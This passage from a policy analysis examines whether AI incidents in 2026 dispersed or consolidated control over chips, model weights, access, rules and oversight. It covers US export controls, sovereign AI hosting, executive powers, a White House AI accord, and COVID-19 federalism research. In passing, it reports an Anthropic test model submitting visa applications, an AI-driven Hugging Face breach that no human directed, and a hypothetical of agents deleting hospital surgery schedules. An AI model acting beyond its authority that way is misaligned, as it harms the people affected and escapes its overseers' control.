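| The American cloud company | Yes, at once | No, unless another part of the service still runs there |
| The US government | Yes, through either company | Not at once, but it can block new chips, spare parts and software updates |
| Z.ai, which made GLM-5.2, or the Chinese government | No | No, but either can withhold future versions |
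| The electricity or network supplier | Yes | Yes |
| The country's own government | Yes, by ending the contract | Yes, by switching off its own servers |

The office still depends on the United States, but a cutoff would take longer to affect it. One lasting 18 days, like the one in June, would have no effect. If the US government blocked chip exports for years, the office would eventually be unable to replace its servers, but it would have time to look for other suppliers. That extra time is most of the benefit a government gets from hosting an open-weight model.

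The price depends on how much the office uses the model. If each letter takes 3,000 tokens, the office uses 3.3 billion tokens in 22 working days. At $4 per million tokens, the American price that Straight Arrow News gives, the old service cost about $13,200 a month. Two servers at $20,000 each cost $40,000 a month, before any extra staff. Switching to them would add nearly $27,000 a month, or about 2.4 cents a letter.

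The office could also keep the American model and prepare a backup. If a European cloud company rented out GLM-5.2 at 18 cents per million tokens, the price of the cheaper Chinese models, the backup would cost about $600 for each month the office used it. The office would still have to test the backup in advance and keep its software compatible with both models. This is probably better value than buying servers if the service can tolerate a few hours of interruption.

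### Cost, quality and foreign chips

European experts disagreed after the cutoff about whether Europe should build its own models or contract for access to foreign ones, according to The Decoder. Opponents of building point out that Europe has fallen behind in AI and lacks large data centers and the power to run them. A national model could take years and billions of euros to train and still lose customers to better American products.

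A contract, however, protects a customer only from the other party. Anthropic stopped serving Europeans in June because its government told it to, and no promise from Anthropic could have overridden an export control. Only a contract between governments could help, and the reported refusal to exempt Britain, one of America's closest allies, suggests that such promises would be hard to get in a crisis. On this point the supporters of building have the better argument, but the same argument supports hosting foreign open-weight models, which costs much less.

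The French AI and Digital Council thinks training models domestically would bring other benefits, such as keeping talented researchers. It also thinks the US restrictions on foreign nationals could help other countries recruit, because many developers at American technology companies are foreigners and might move to European, Canadian or Asian labs. The Commerce letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models for two weeks, which must have made some of them reconsider where they worked.

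The gap in quality matters less for routine office work than for cyber defense. Apertus may be good enough to summarize letters or translate a form, and a weaker model is much better than one that a foreign government has switched off. In cyber defense, a model's usefulness depends on what the attackers have. The Council calls the loss of models like Mythos a first-order vulnerability, but a defender who replaced Mythos 5 with a national model would have the same vulnerability every day instead of for 18 days. National models are therefore weakest in cyber defense, where governments have the most reason to want them. Supporters could reply that countries should train specialized security models or share the cost of one, and the Council does want European countries to set aside part of their joint computing capacity for frontier research.

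The most serious objection to calling these programs sovereign is that all four run mainly on American chips from Nvidia. The US government has far firmer legal authority to require licenses for chip exports than it had for Fable 5. The United Arab Emirates has one of the world's most ambitious AI programs, including a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, but it had to wait until November 2025 for the US government to let G42, its leading AI company, buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The campus may give the Emirates influence over countries that rent computing power there, but it won't make the Emirates independent of the US.

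Supporters answer that chips, once delivered, keep working without the seller's permission. A country that buys enough of them before a dispute can run its models for several years. Unlike access to a hosted model, the chips would lose value gradually. This argument holds as long as governments buy early and the United States doesn't require chips to have remote controls, such as the location checks some members of Congress have proposed.

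### More power at home

Sovereign AI can free a country from foreign control, but it can also give the government more power over its own citizens. If a government agency runs the model that most people use, it could record their questions or instruct the model to avoid certain subjects. Foreign providers can do this too, but unlike a government, they can't arrest users for their questions.

In the earlier example, three companies with 50, 30 and 20 percent of AI requests gave an effective number of controllers of about 2.6. Suppose all three are American and have these shares in another country, where a new national model then takes a fifth of each company's requests. The companies' shares fall to 40, 24 and 16 percent, the national model has 20 percent, and the effective number rises to about 3.5. If the government instead bans foreign models and requires everyone to use the national one,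 the effective number in that country falls to 1. The world gains a developer in both cases, but residents have more choice only in the first.

Supporters of public models reply that openness can limit a government's power. Switzerland's universities published the weights of Apertus, so a Swiss newspaper can run its own copy, and no official can read its questions or change its answers. Anyone can also study the published training methods for signs of political bias. But running a private copy protects only people with suitable hardware or a host they trust. Anyone who uses the model through a government website would still have to rely on privacy law and independent courts.

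India's approach offers a different protection. The government rents subsidized chips to many startups and universities instead of running a single model itself, so several developers can compete for users. But it also decides who gets the chips, and a company that depends on them may hesitate to release a model that offends the government.

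## How executive power and scarce chips pull control back to the center

A deadlock in Congress leaves the president free to use powers that earlier Congresses granted. In June 2026, one letter from the Commerce Department was enough to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. After a worse incident, the president could use powers like this to take back some of the control that states, cities and users had gained. The supply of advanced chips also limits dispersal, because very few companies can design or make them.

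### What a president can do without Congress

| Power | Legal basis | Speed | Main limit in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Days | A company must show that the agency exceeded the act or violated the Constitution |
| Procurement | A 1949 law on federal purchasing, and agencies' power to make contracts | Days to cancel a contract, months to sign one | Judges can block conditions that have little to do with purchasing, or that punish speech |
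| Emergency statutes | Defense Production Act of 1950; International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | Days or weeks | The president can do only what the statute allows |
| Prosecution | Laws on computer crime and fraud | Months or years | Prosecutors usually have to prove intent |
| Informal pressure | None | Hours | Officials may not threaten a company to suppress speech |

Export controls have worked fastest on AI so far. They took Fable 5 offline three days after its release. Schneider (2026) writes in *Emergency Pod* that a phone call from Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy apparently helped trigger the letter imposing the controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export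 Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Commerce relied partly on a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies."

If a court rejected the theory behind that letter, Commerce might try another. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items. Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual procedure for challenging agencies in court. A control on publishing weights would be easier to challenge, because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether weights get the same protection.

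The government can also use its position as a customer. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A president could require companies that want this work to accept safety tests or security rules. But in 2022 appeals courts blocked President Joe Biden's COVID-19 vaccine mandate for federal contractors because they thought it exceeded his power to manage purchasing.

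Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department also tested the limits of executive power. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

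Emergency statutes give the president broader powers. Under the Defense Production Act, a president could require suppliers to fill government orders for chips or data center capacity before those of private customers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency block many dealings with foreigners. Courts have enforced the limits of such powers. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. In 2020 federal judges blocked President Donald Trump's restrictions on TikTok, partly because the 1977 act exempts "informational materials." The publisher of an open-weight model might also claim that exemption. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the same act does not authorize tariffs.

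Those tariffs had been in force for about a year by then. If a president cut off a startup's chips and lost in court a year later, the order could still have changed who controls AI, because the startup might have shut down by then.

Prosecution is slower and reaches fewer people. Trump's executive order of June 2 told the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). These laws suit cases where a criminal directs an AI agent, but they fit the Hugging Face breach poorly because no human directed the attack and prosecutors would have trouble proving that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

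Officials can apply informal pressure without a statute, by calling a chief executive whose company depends on government contracts and export licenses. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce a company into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech, but to enforce that limit, a company must be willing to sue and must prove the threat.

Companies can also put pressure on the president. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how a few last-minute calls derailed an executive order in May, even though the order disclaimed any mandatory authority over the industry. Trump signed the order on June 2, and Pompilio found it nearly identical to a draft that had leaked on May 22. The calls seem to have delayed the order without changing much in it.

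That order also set up a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models. It is probably voluntary in part because the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to vet models before release, a problem discussed in Scaling Laws' *Rapid Response* (2026), a podcast on AI law. The National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* suggests that developers are being pressured to volunteer. A developer can legally refuse, but it may soon need an export license from the same government.

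### What the White House built in the fall of 2026

After the summer's breaches, the administration created several new arrangements in about two months. Their names include "Super Intelligence" because Trump signed an order on September 29 telling agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence."

| Step | Date | Who has to comply | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 29 | Nobody, though six companies promised to | The accord has no penalties |
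| Super Intelligence Force | Leaders named October 4, charter adopted October 15 | Nobody outside the government | Its members can use the powers of their own agencies |
| Justice Department task force | Created October 13, announced November 5 | Federal prosecutors | The attorney general can overrule or discipline them |
| Guidance on companies' safeguards | December 3 | Nobody directly | Prosecutors can count weak safeguards against a company they investigate |

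Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the accord. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and to keep them from entering other people's systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check whether those controls work, and a committee of independent board members receives both sets of findings. The accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

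Trump called the accord "morally binding." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. The accord's text allows for later laws or regulations based on its measures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed only to "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. These deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice, but the accord still gives the White House no way to penalize a company that misses one.

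The promises could also become partly enforceable through the FTC, which has long treated a company's failure to keep a public promise, such as a privacy policy, as deceiving consumers. It could make the same argument against a signatory that claimed to have an independent auditor and didn't. Nobody has tested this on the accord, and the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to consumers.

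The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), but its leaders have some through their own jobs. Jay Clayton, who chairs the force, oversees the intelligence agencies. Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor runs the agency that manages federal employees. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff and will consider how the government could respond better to AI incidents under existing authorities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

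In October the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is building a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches and bypassed safeguards. The force asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks from cyberattacks, biology and loss of control over models. But it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The force's 120-day clock runs out in mid-February 2027.

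No federal reporting law therefore backs the warning about late notification. California already requires certain reports within 15 days, so a lab that kept quiet about a serious incident could face a state penalty. At the federal level, it would risk only the White House's displeasure, though that still matters to a company that sells to the Pentagon.

The Justice Department's task force has more direct power, but mainly over the department's own staff. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle. The memo that created the task force doesn't require its approval, and prosecutors can skip the notice in an emergency, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. National Law Review expects the extra step to slow investigations somewhat and to give companies' lawyers another office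 to appeal to. The task force also absorbed the group that Executive Order 14365 set up to sue states over their AI laws, so a single body now coordinates federal AI prosecutions and the campaign against state regulation.

The task force changes the number of independent controllers very little, because the more than 90 US attorneys already answered to the attorney general. But a US attorney will now find it harder to start a case against a frontier lab without Washington's knowledge.

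The December guidance may affect companies more. When prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, they consider how seriously it tried to prevent the crime. The guidance covers how to judge those efforts at companies that develop or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026). Stephen Weiss, a co-chair of the task force, said that companies should "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing." A general counsel will probably treat that as a to-do list. The department can thus influence how companies run AI agents without writing a regulation, but only if those companies think prosecution is plausible.

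Higgs expected presidents to gain most from a crisis, and the events of 2026 only partly fit his account. Trump gained new organizations and a closer view of the labs, but Congress gave him no new powers, and he didn't ask for any that would bind the companies.

### The federal testing center

The government's testers work at a small division of the Commerce Department called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the White House recently asked the center's officials to also report informally to a White House office. The claim comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

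The center was already weak. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April it hired a director who was gone within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. It has stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or hide findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others argue that White House attention could bring the center prominence and money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more of both.

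Under the definition of dispersal used here, the center never counted as an independent controller, since the Commerce secretary answers to the president. It was useful to other controllers because it published federal test reports, which a state regulator, a foreign government or a hospital could use to make its own decision about a model. If the center tests in secret and tells only the White House, those outsiders lose this information while the president keeps it. Control over oversight then consolidates even though no agency has gained a new power.

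The labs' private auditors could fill part of the gap, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit what the auditors see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks what role is left for government testing if the companies are also setting up their own tests.

### Few companies can train a frontier model

Presidential powers can lapse, and courts can strike them down. Dispersal also has a physical limit, because training a frontier model takes many advanced chips in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections.

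| Stage | Who holds it | Effective number of controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, with more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by an estimate from the research group Epoch AI; Google and Amazon designed much of the rest | Less than 2.8 |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC of Taiwan, with about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, by common estimates | About 1.2 |
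| Large clusters, by country | The United States with about 75 percent and China with about 15 percent, in a 2025 Epoch AI study | About 1.7 |

The effective numbers use the formula for N given earlier. The figure for clusters is the least certain, because the study covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The study also found that companies' share of the computing power in these clusters rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell.

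Chip design is less dispersed than the design row makes it look. Google and Amazon compete with Nvidia, but all three have TSMC make their most important AI chips. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A new chip designer therefore competes with Nvidia but also becomes another TSMC customer.

The number of chips needed for a training run is:

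chips = total operations / (useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training)

California's frontier-AI law starts at 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, an older chip that is still common, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-run project gets perhaps 40 percent of that. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds. The project would need:

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

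The chips would draw about 45 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment. The chips alone would cost almost $1 billion at $30,000 each. A well-funded startup could raise the approximately $140 million needed to rent them for the 90 days at $2 per chip per hour, but it would then depend on whoever owns the data center.

Newer chips would reduce the number, while failed runs and experiments would increase the total. Labs also continue to exceed 10²⁶, so the example shows the minimum needed to train a frontier model some time ago.

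Chip scarcity constrains developers less if they are willing to trail the frontier. The largest Chinese models released so far used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which by the same calculation takes about 6,400 chips. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000, so a small rich country could have enough hardware to train a model of that size today. It would still need skilled staff, data and a government willing to commit most of the machine to training for three months, and it would depend on US export licenses for the chips to replace that machine.

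### Running a finished model takes much less

GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used during the breach, needs 372 gigabytes for its weights at 4 bits per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640. After the weights are loaded, 268 gigabytes remain for the text the model is working on. The server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as eight average American homes.

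The eight chips that run GLM-5.2 are one eight-hundredth of the 6,400 in the training example, and one four-thousandth of the 32,000. A government could find a training cluster from its electricity bill, but to stop an organization from running GLM-5.2, it would have to find a machine the size of a large suitcase.

But one server is enough only for an organization, not for a chatbot with many millions of users. Suppose a server can process 2,000 tokens a second across all its users (an invented but plausible figure), or about 173 million a day. The benefits office in the earlier example used 150 million tokens each working day, so one server could do the work if the office spread it over day and night. A chatbot with 100 million daily users who each use 5,000 tokens would have to process 500 billion tokens a day, which would take about 2,900 such servers with 23,000 chips in total.

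Running a model for a whole population can take as many chips as training it. Open weights let thousands of hospitals, companies and city governments run their own AI, but most people will keep using the servers of a few large companies. If an incident led the government to ration chips, the organizations running their own AI would be the last affected.

### How security rules can favor large companies

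After an incident, officials often want the strongest models in fewer hands. They may demand guarded data centers, staff with security clearances and records of every user. A large lab can pay for these measures and may already have them in place for military work. Even if the rules don't mention company size, a startup that can't pay loses access to the best models or the best contracts. As a result, the large lab earns more and can afford the next round of requirements.

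Suppose 50 security companies of equal size all use the same frontier model. After an attack, the developer limits the model to five vetted firms. The effective number of firms with a say in how to apply the model falls from 50 to 5, and the other 45 have to compete with weaker tools.

Several developments in 2026 suggest that control is moving back to the center. When the Commerce Department eased its June restrictions, approved organizations got Mythos 5 back first. OpenAI lets only vetted defenders use its strongest cyber capabilities. Eight companies have agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. The accord's six signatories will meet regularly to develop standards for the whole industry, and all but Nvidia are known mainly for their own models or apps.

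Clayton may go further and let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows this approach from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could move faster than Congress and would know the technology better than most officials. But if developers had to join to sell their models, and the largest labs wrote the conditions for joining, those labs could block new competitors.

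Congress could also favor incumbents, even if it acts for good reasons. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests a law requiring companies to protect their weights from Chinese theft before they train more powerful models, and he thinks such measures could win large majorities in both parties. Better security would reduce a real danger, but the law would also favor large labs unless it exempted small ones.

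There is less evidence so far that any of this has shut out newcomers. The accord's obligations fall on the companies that signed it, so a startup that didn't sign doesn't have to be audited. Microsoft didn't sign, and no penalty has been announced. The June restrictions hit Anthropic, an incumbent, hardest. It lost its two best models for more than two weeks while its rivals kept selling theirs. The vetted programs mostly cover cyber capabilities, where there is a strong case for checking users.

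Open-weight models also limit what an incumbent can gain. The 45 firms without access to the frontier model could run an open one on their own servers, though it would be a few months behind. Being on the approved list is therefore worth most in the first months after a new model appears.

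## Which conditions make a response fragment

Scarce chips and presidential powers favor consolidation after an incident, while state laws, open-weight models and national AI programs favor dispersal. Six questions help to predict which will matter more in a particular case:

1. Who gets the blame? An agency that lacked money or staff usually gets more of both, while one with a conflict of interest is more likely to lose authority. If people blame a company, its customers may leave and several governments may investigate it.
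2. Is a central plan ready? Congress has several. In June, Roll Call was already describing "growing ranks" of AI frameworks there. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has since proposed letting the government halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe, according to Lau and colleagues.
3. Can the legislature pass the plan? If it can't, states keep whatever power they have. If it can, much depends on whether the law sets a floor or a ceiling for them.
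4. Can the executive act alone? On November 16, for example, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. It didn't need a vote in Congress.
5. Do states or cities have jurisdiction? They can regulate hospitals, police, land use and consumer products, but not exports or the military.
6. Do users and other countries have substitutes? A hospital may be able to change models in a week. A country that wants to replace its American chips may need decades.

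A deadlock in Congress does little to disperse control over chips, because that control depends mainly on executive power and the lack of substitutes. Control over rules depends much more on Congress and the states.

### Eight earlier cases

The table applies the questions to events from earlier sections. Older technologies had no model weights, so "access" here means who could use a product or get at the data.

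| Case | Who got most of the blame | Central plan ready? | Did the legislature pass it? | Could the executive act alone? | Did states or cities have jurisdiction? | Substitutes | Outcome by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | The attackers, then intelligence agencies | Yes | Yes, within seven weeks | Yes | Barely | None | Rules and oversight consolidated; the government gained access to more data |
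| ChoicePoint data theft, 2005 | The company | Rival bills | No | Only by suing companies | Yes, states | None, since people had not chosen ChoicePoint | Rules and oversight dispersed to states; access hardly changed |
| Snowden disclosures, 2013 | The NSA and, abroad, American companies | Yes, for phone records | Yes, after two years | Yes, over its own spying | US states barely; foreign governments did | Encryption, but few rivals to the largest clouds | Access to messages dispersed to users; rules and oversight dispersed abroad |
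| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Facebook | Rival bills | No | Only by suing companies | Yes, states | Few | Rules and oversight dispersed slowly; access hardly changed |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018–2019 | Boeing and the FAA | Yes | Yes | Yes | US states no; foreign regulators did | Foreign safety reviews | Oversight consolidated at home and dispersed abroad |
| Facial recognition, 2019–2021 | Police | No | No | Only over federal agencies | Yes, cities and states | Searches by other police forces | Rules dispersed to cities; access fell for local police only |
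| Medicare portal breach, 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | Not yet | Partly | Barely | Few | Rules set to consolidate within Australia; oversight of American labs set to disperse worldwide |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | OpenAI | Rival bills | Not so far | Partly | Yes, states | Open-weight models | Oversight dispersed slightly; OpenAI tightened access to its weights; rules hardly changed so far |

After the ChoicePoint data breach, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and in the dispute over facial recognition, rulemaking in the United States spread to states or cities. Each time, Congress passed no general law, and states or cities had the authority to act. After September 11, by contrast, officials had a plan ready and Congress passed it quickly. The availability of substitutes mattered more for dispersing access than for dispersing rules. Encryption, for example, put some messages out of the NSA's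 reach.

Most of these cases became well known because they changed something, and the table omits the many scandals that didn't. It therefore can't show what share of all incidents disperse control (the base rate). It also can't isolate the effect of each condition, because six yes-or-no questions have 64 possible combinations of answers and there are only eight cases. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, which makes it easy to find conditions that fit.

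### Did COVID-19 centralize power?

Research on COVID-19 largely avoids the problem of leaving out cases where power did not move, because the pandemic reached every country within months. Kleider and Toubeau (2024), in *Evaluating Territorial Authority over Policy Responses to the Crisis*, scored 13 democracies on two scales for each month of 2020.

One scale, from 0 to 3, measures what regional governments such as American states could decide. A region scores 0 if it could neither tighten nor loosen national restrictions, and 3 if it could set its own rules for schools, businesses, events, transport and travel, and order people to stay at home. The other scale, from 0 to 2, measures how much regional and national leaders made decisions together. A score of 0 means they held no meetings or purely informational ones, and 2 means they met frequently and could make binding decisions at those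 meetings.

| Country | Regional power, first wave | Shared decisions, first wave | Regional power, summer 2020 | Shared decisions, summer 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Germany | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Australia | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Switzerland | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Eight of the 13 countries took power from their regions in the first wave, and none gave regions more. But five of the eight, including Switzerland, gave power back in the summer as cases fell. Austria, Belgium and Italy centralized again in the autumn, though less than before. This suggests that governments centralize when a crisis is urgent and unfamiliar, and that the change is often temporary.

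Federations were less likely to centralize. Seven of the 13 countries are federations, and only Austria, Belgium and Switzerland took power from their regions. IACL-AIDC Blog's *COVID-19* also reports no marked tendency toward centralization among federations, though it notes that Germany's "federal emergency brake" complicates this finding. In April 2021, four months after Kleider and Toubeau's data end, Germany adopted the brake, which imposed national restrictions on districts with high infection rates.

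The four countries in the table had different laws and institutions. A 2012 Swiss law let the national government act without consulting the cantons, the country's regional governments, in an "extraordinary" situation. The government declared one on March 16, 2020, and resumed consulting the cantons in mid-June. Germany also had a federal infection law, but *COVID-19 and Territorial Policy Dynamics in Western Europe* describes the federal government mediating among the 16 states instead of bypassing them. Australia's prime minister and state leaders set up a National Cabinet that met almost daily. In the United States, governors formed three regional blocs to coordinate, without binding agreements, and people still dispute whether the president could have ordered a national lockdown.

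The American response to COVID-19 was badly fragmented, but it didn't disperse control as defined here, because the states already held the power they used. The pandemic is therefore better evidence of how often crises consolidate control than of how often they disperse it.

### Why some countries coordinated

Why did some governments work together while others centralized or went separate ways? Kleider and Toubeau (2026), in *What Determines the Responses of Multi-Level States to Crises?*, split 2020 into four periods, which gave them 52 observations of the same 13 countries. They scored from 0 to 1 how fully each observation fitted an outcome, such as coordination, and how fully it fitted each possible condition. A condition counts as necessary if the outcome almost never appears without it. The test is:

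consistency = sum of the smaller score in each pair / sum of the outcome scores

In an invented example, three observations score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on the outcome and 1, 0.7 and 0.6 on the condition. The smaller score in each pair is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1.9. Dividing this by the sum of the outcome scores, 2, gives a consistency of 0.95, above the usual threshold of 0.9.

Countries that coordinated instead of centralizing nearly always had established institutions that give regions a share in national decisions, such as an upper chamber that represents them. Consistency was 0.904 from March onward, only just above the threshold, and 0.873 for the whole year. Countries whose regions acted independently had central and regional governments that disagreed about whether to put the economy or containing the virus first. This result was clearer, with a consistency of 0.94, but it rests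 on only three countries, the United States, Canada and Britain.

Switzerland is the exception that Kleider and Toubeau find hardest to explain. It had strong shared institutions and little party disagreement, yet it centralized. They suggest that negotiating with 26 cantons would have taken too long. The 2012 law probably mattered too, because it let the government act at once without new powers. Canada also had an emergency law, but the provincial premiers rejected Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's attempt to use it in April 2020. Even with the legal power to act, a president or prime minister may still need cooperation from the people who would carry out the orders.

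### Economic crises and the longer record

Over longer periods, most federations have centralized, but crises explain less of this than Higgs's ratchet would suggest. *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2019) scored six federations every ten years from their founding to 2010, in 22 policy areas and on five fiscal measures. In the United States, 89 percent of changes in lawmaking power favored the center, while Canada moved slightly the other way. Some bursts of centralization coincided with wars and economic crises, but many steps toward the center came in calm decades, and countries sometimes undid much of their wartime centralization. Scores taken every ten years would miss shifts that lasted only months, as many did during COVID-19.

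Studies differ on whether economic crises centralize public finances. *The Effect of Crises on Fiscal and Political Recentralization* (Canavire-Bacarreza, Evia Salas and Martinez-Vazquez, 2021) used data from 75 countries and found that several kinds of crisis moved public money toward the central government. The change tended to last after banking and inflation crises. Crises over domestic borrowing instead increased the local share of revenue. *The Global Crisis and Intergovernmental Relations* (de Mello and Jalles, 2018) found that local shares of both spending and revenue rose with the global financial crisis.

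These shares are a rough guide to power. If a recession cuts national tax revenue by 20 percent and local revenue by 10 percent, the local share rises even though cities have gained no new authority. The COVID-19 scores are more relevant because they record who could make decisions.

Even so, the COVID-19 findings apply only partly to AI. Kleider and Toubeau expect them to hold in crises that affect much of a country, where one region's choices affect its neighbors and regions already have relevant powers. An AI attack on hospitals could be such a crisis. But American states have no power over chip exports or military AI, so the findings are most useful for the rules layer.

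The White House's relations with the states will probably matter after an AI incident. In 2027, Trump will face Democratic governors in most states. The COVID-19 study measured disagreement over the virus, so views on AI may matter more than party. A Republican state that wants strict AI rules could also resist the White House, as Doug Fiefia tried to do in Utah.

### A calculation for the rules layer

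An invented example shows how much depends on the president. After an incident, suppose Congress has a 20 percent chance of passing a law that overrides state AI rules. If it doesn't, there is a 40 percent chance that the president finds another way to stop the states, for instance by threatening their federal funds. The chance of no central action is:

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Control over the rules can then disperse in three ways. A large state could pass its first serious AI law, a group of smaller states could adopt a common law, or a big city could regulate AI companies. Suppose these fail with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

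1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.9

The chance of dispersal is 0.48 × 0.9, or about 43 percent. The chance of central action is 52 percent, and the chance that nothing changes is 5 percent.

If the president's chance of stopping the states rises from 40 to 80 percent, the chance of no central action falls to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the chance of dispersal falls to about 14 percent. If a state or city were certain to act, the chance of dispersal would rise only from the original 43 percent to 48. With these numbers, a forecaster would learn more by following the White House than by following another promising state bill.

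It is doubtful that states act independently, though, because the same lobbyists, court rulings and White House threats can affect many of them at once. State politicians also coordinate. Broadband Breakfast reports that Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead a national task force of state lawmakers on AI policy. If several states adopt similar wording and a court rejects it in one, the other states' laws are vulnerable too.

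If the links are as strong as possible, the smaller states and the city succeed only when the large state does. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 60 percent instead of 90, and the chance of dispersal falls to 0.48 × 0.6, or about 29 percent.

States don't always respond to the same pressure in the same way. In 2026, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law after the technology trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Congress fails to act, states may become more likely to legislate, because their legislators can point to the gap in federal law. The calculation also assumes that a federal law rules out dispersal, but a law with floor preemption, which sets a minimum that states can exceed, would not.

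### Three invented incidents

The likely direction of control differs by layer and by incident.

| Layer | A closed model disrupts hospitals | A military AI agent harms allies | Criminals use an open-weight model against water utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Little change | Little change for years | Slight consolidation if Washington tightens exports |
| Weights | Little change, though labs guard them more closely | Slow dispersal as allies train their own models | No change for existing copies; consolidation for new models |
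| Access | Consolidation for some weeks, then modest dispersal | Dispersal abroad; little change at home | Consolidation for users who obey the law |
| Rules | Dispersal to states | Dispersal abroad; little change at home | Consolidation |
| Oversight | Dispersal | Dispersal if evidence gets out | Consolidation |

#### A closed model disrupts hospitals

Suppose that in March 2027, agents running on an American lab's closed model delete surgery schedules at 60 hospitals in nine states. The hospitals cancel operations for a week, and several patients die.

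Most people would blame the lab, so several governments would have a reason to investigate it. New York's reporting law would already be in force, and most state legislatures would be in session. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. Some of the new attorneys general would probably want to show that they can take on a technology company.

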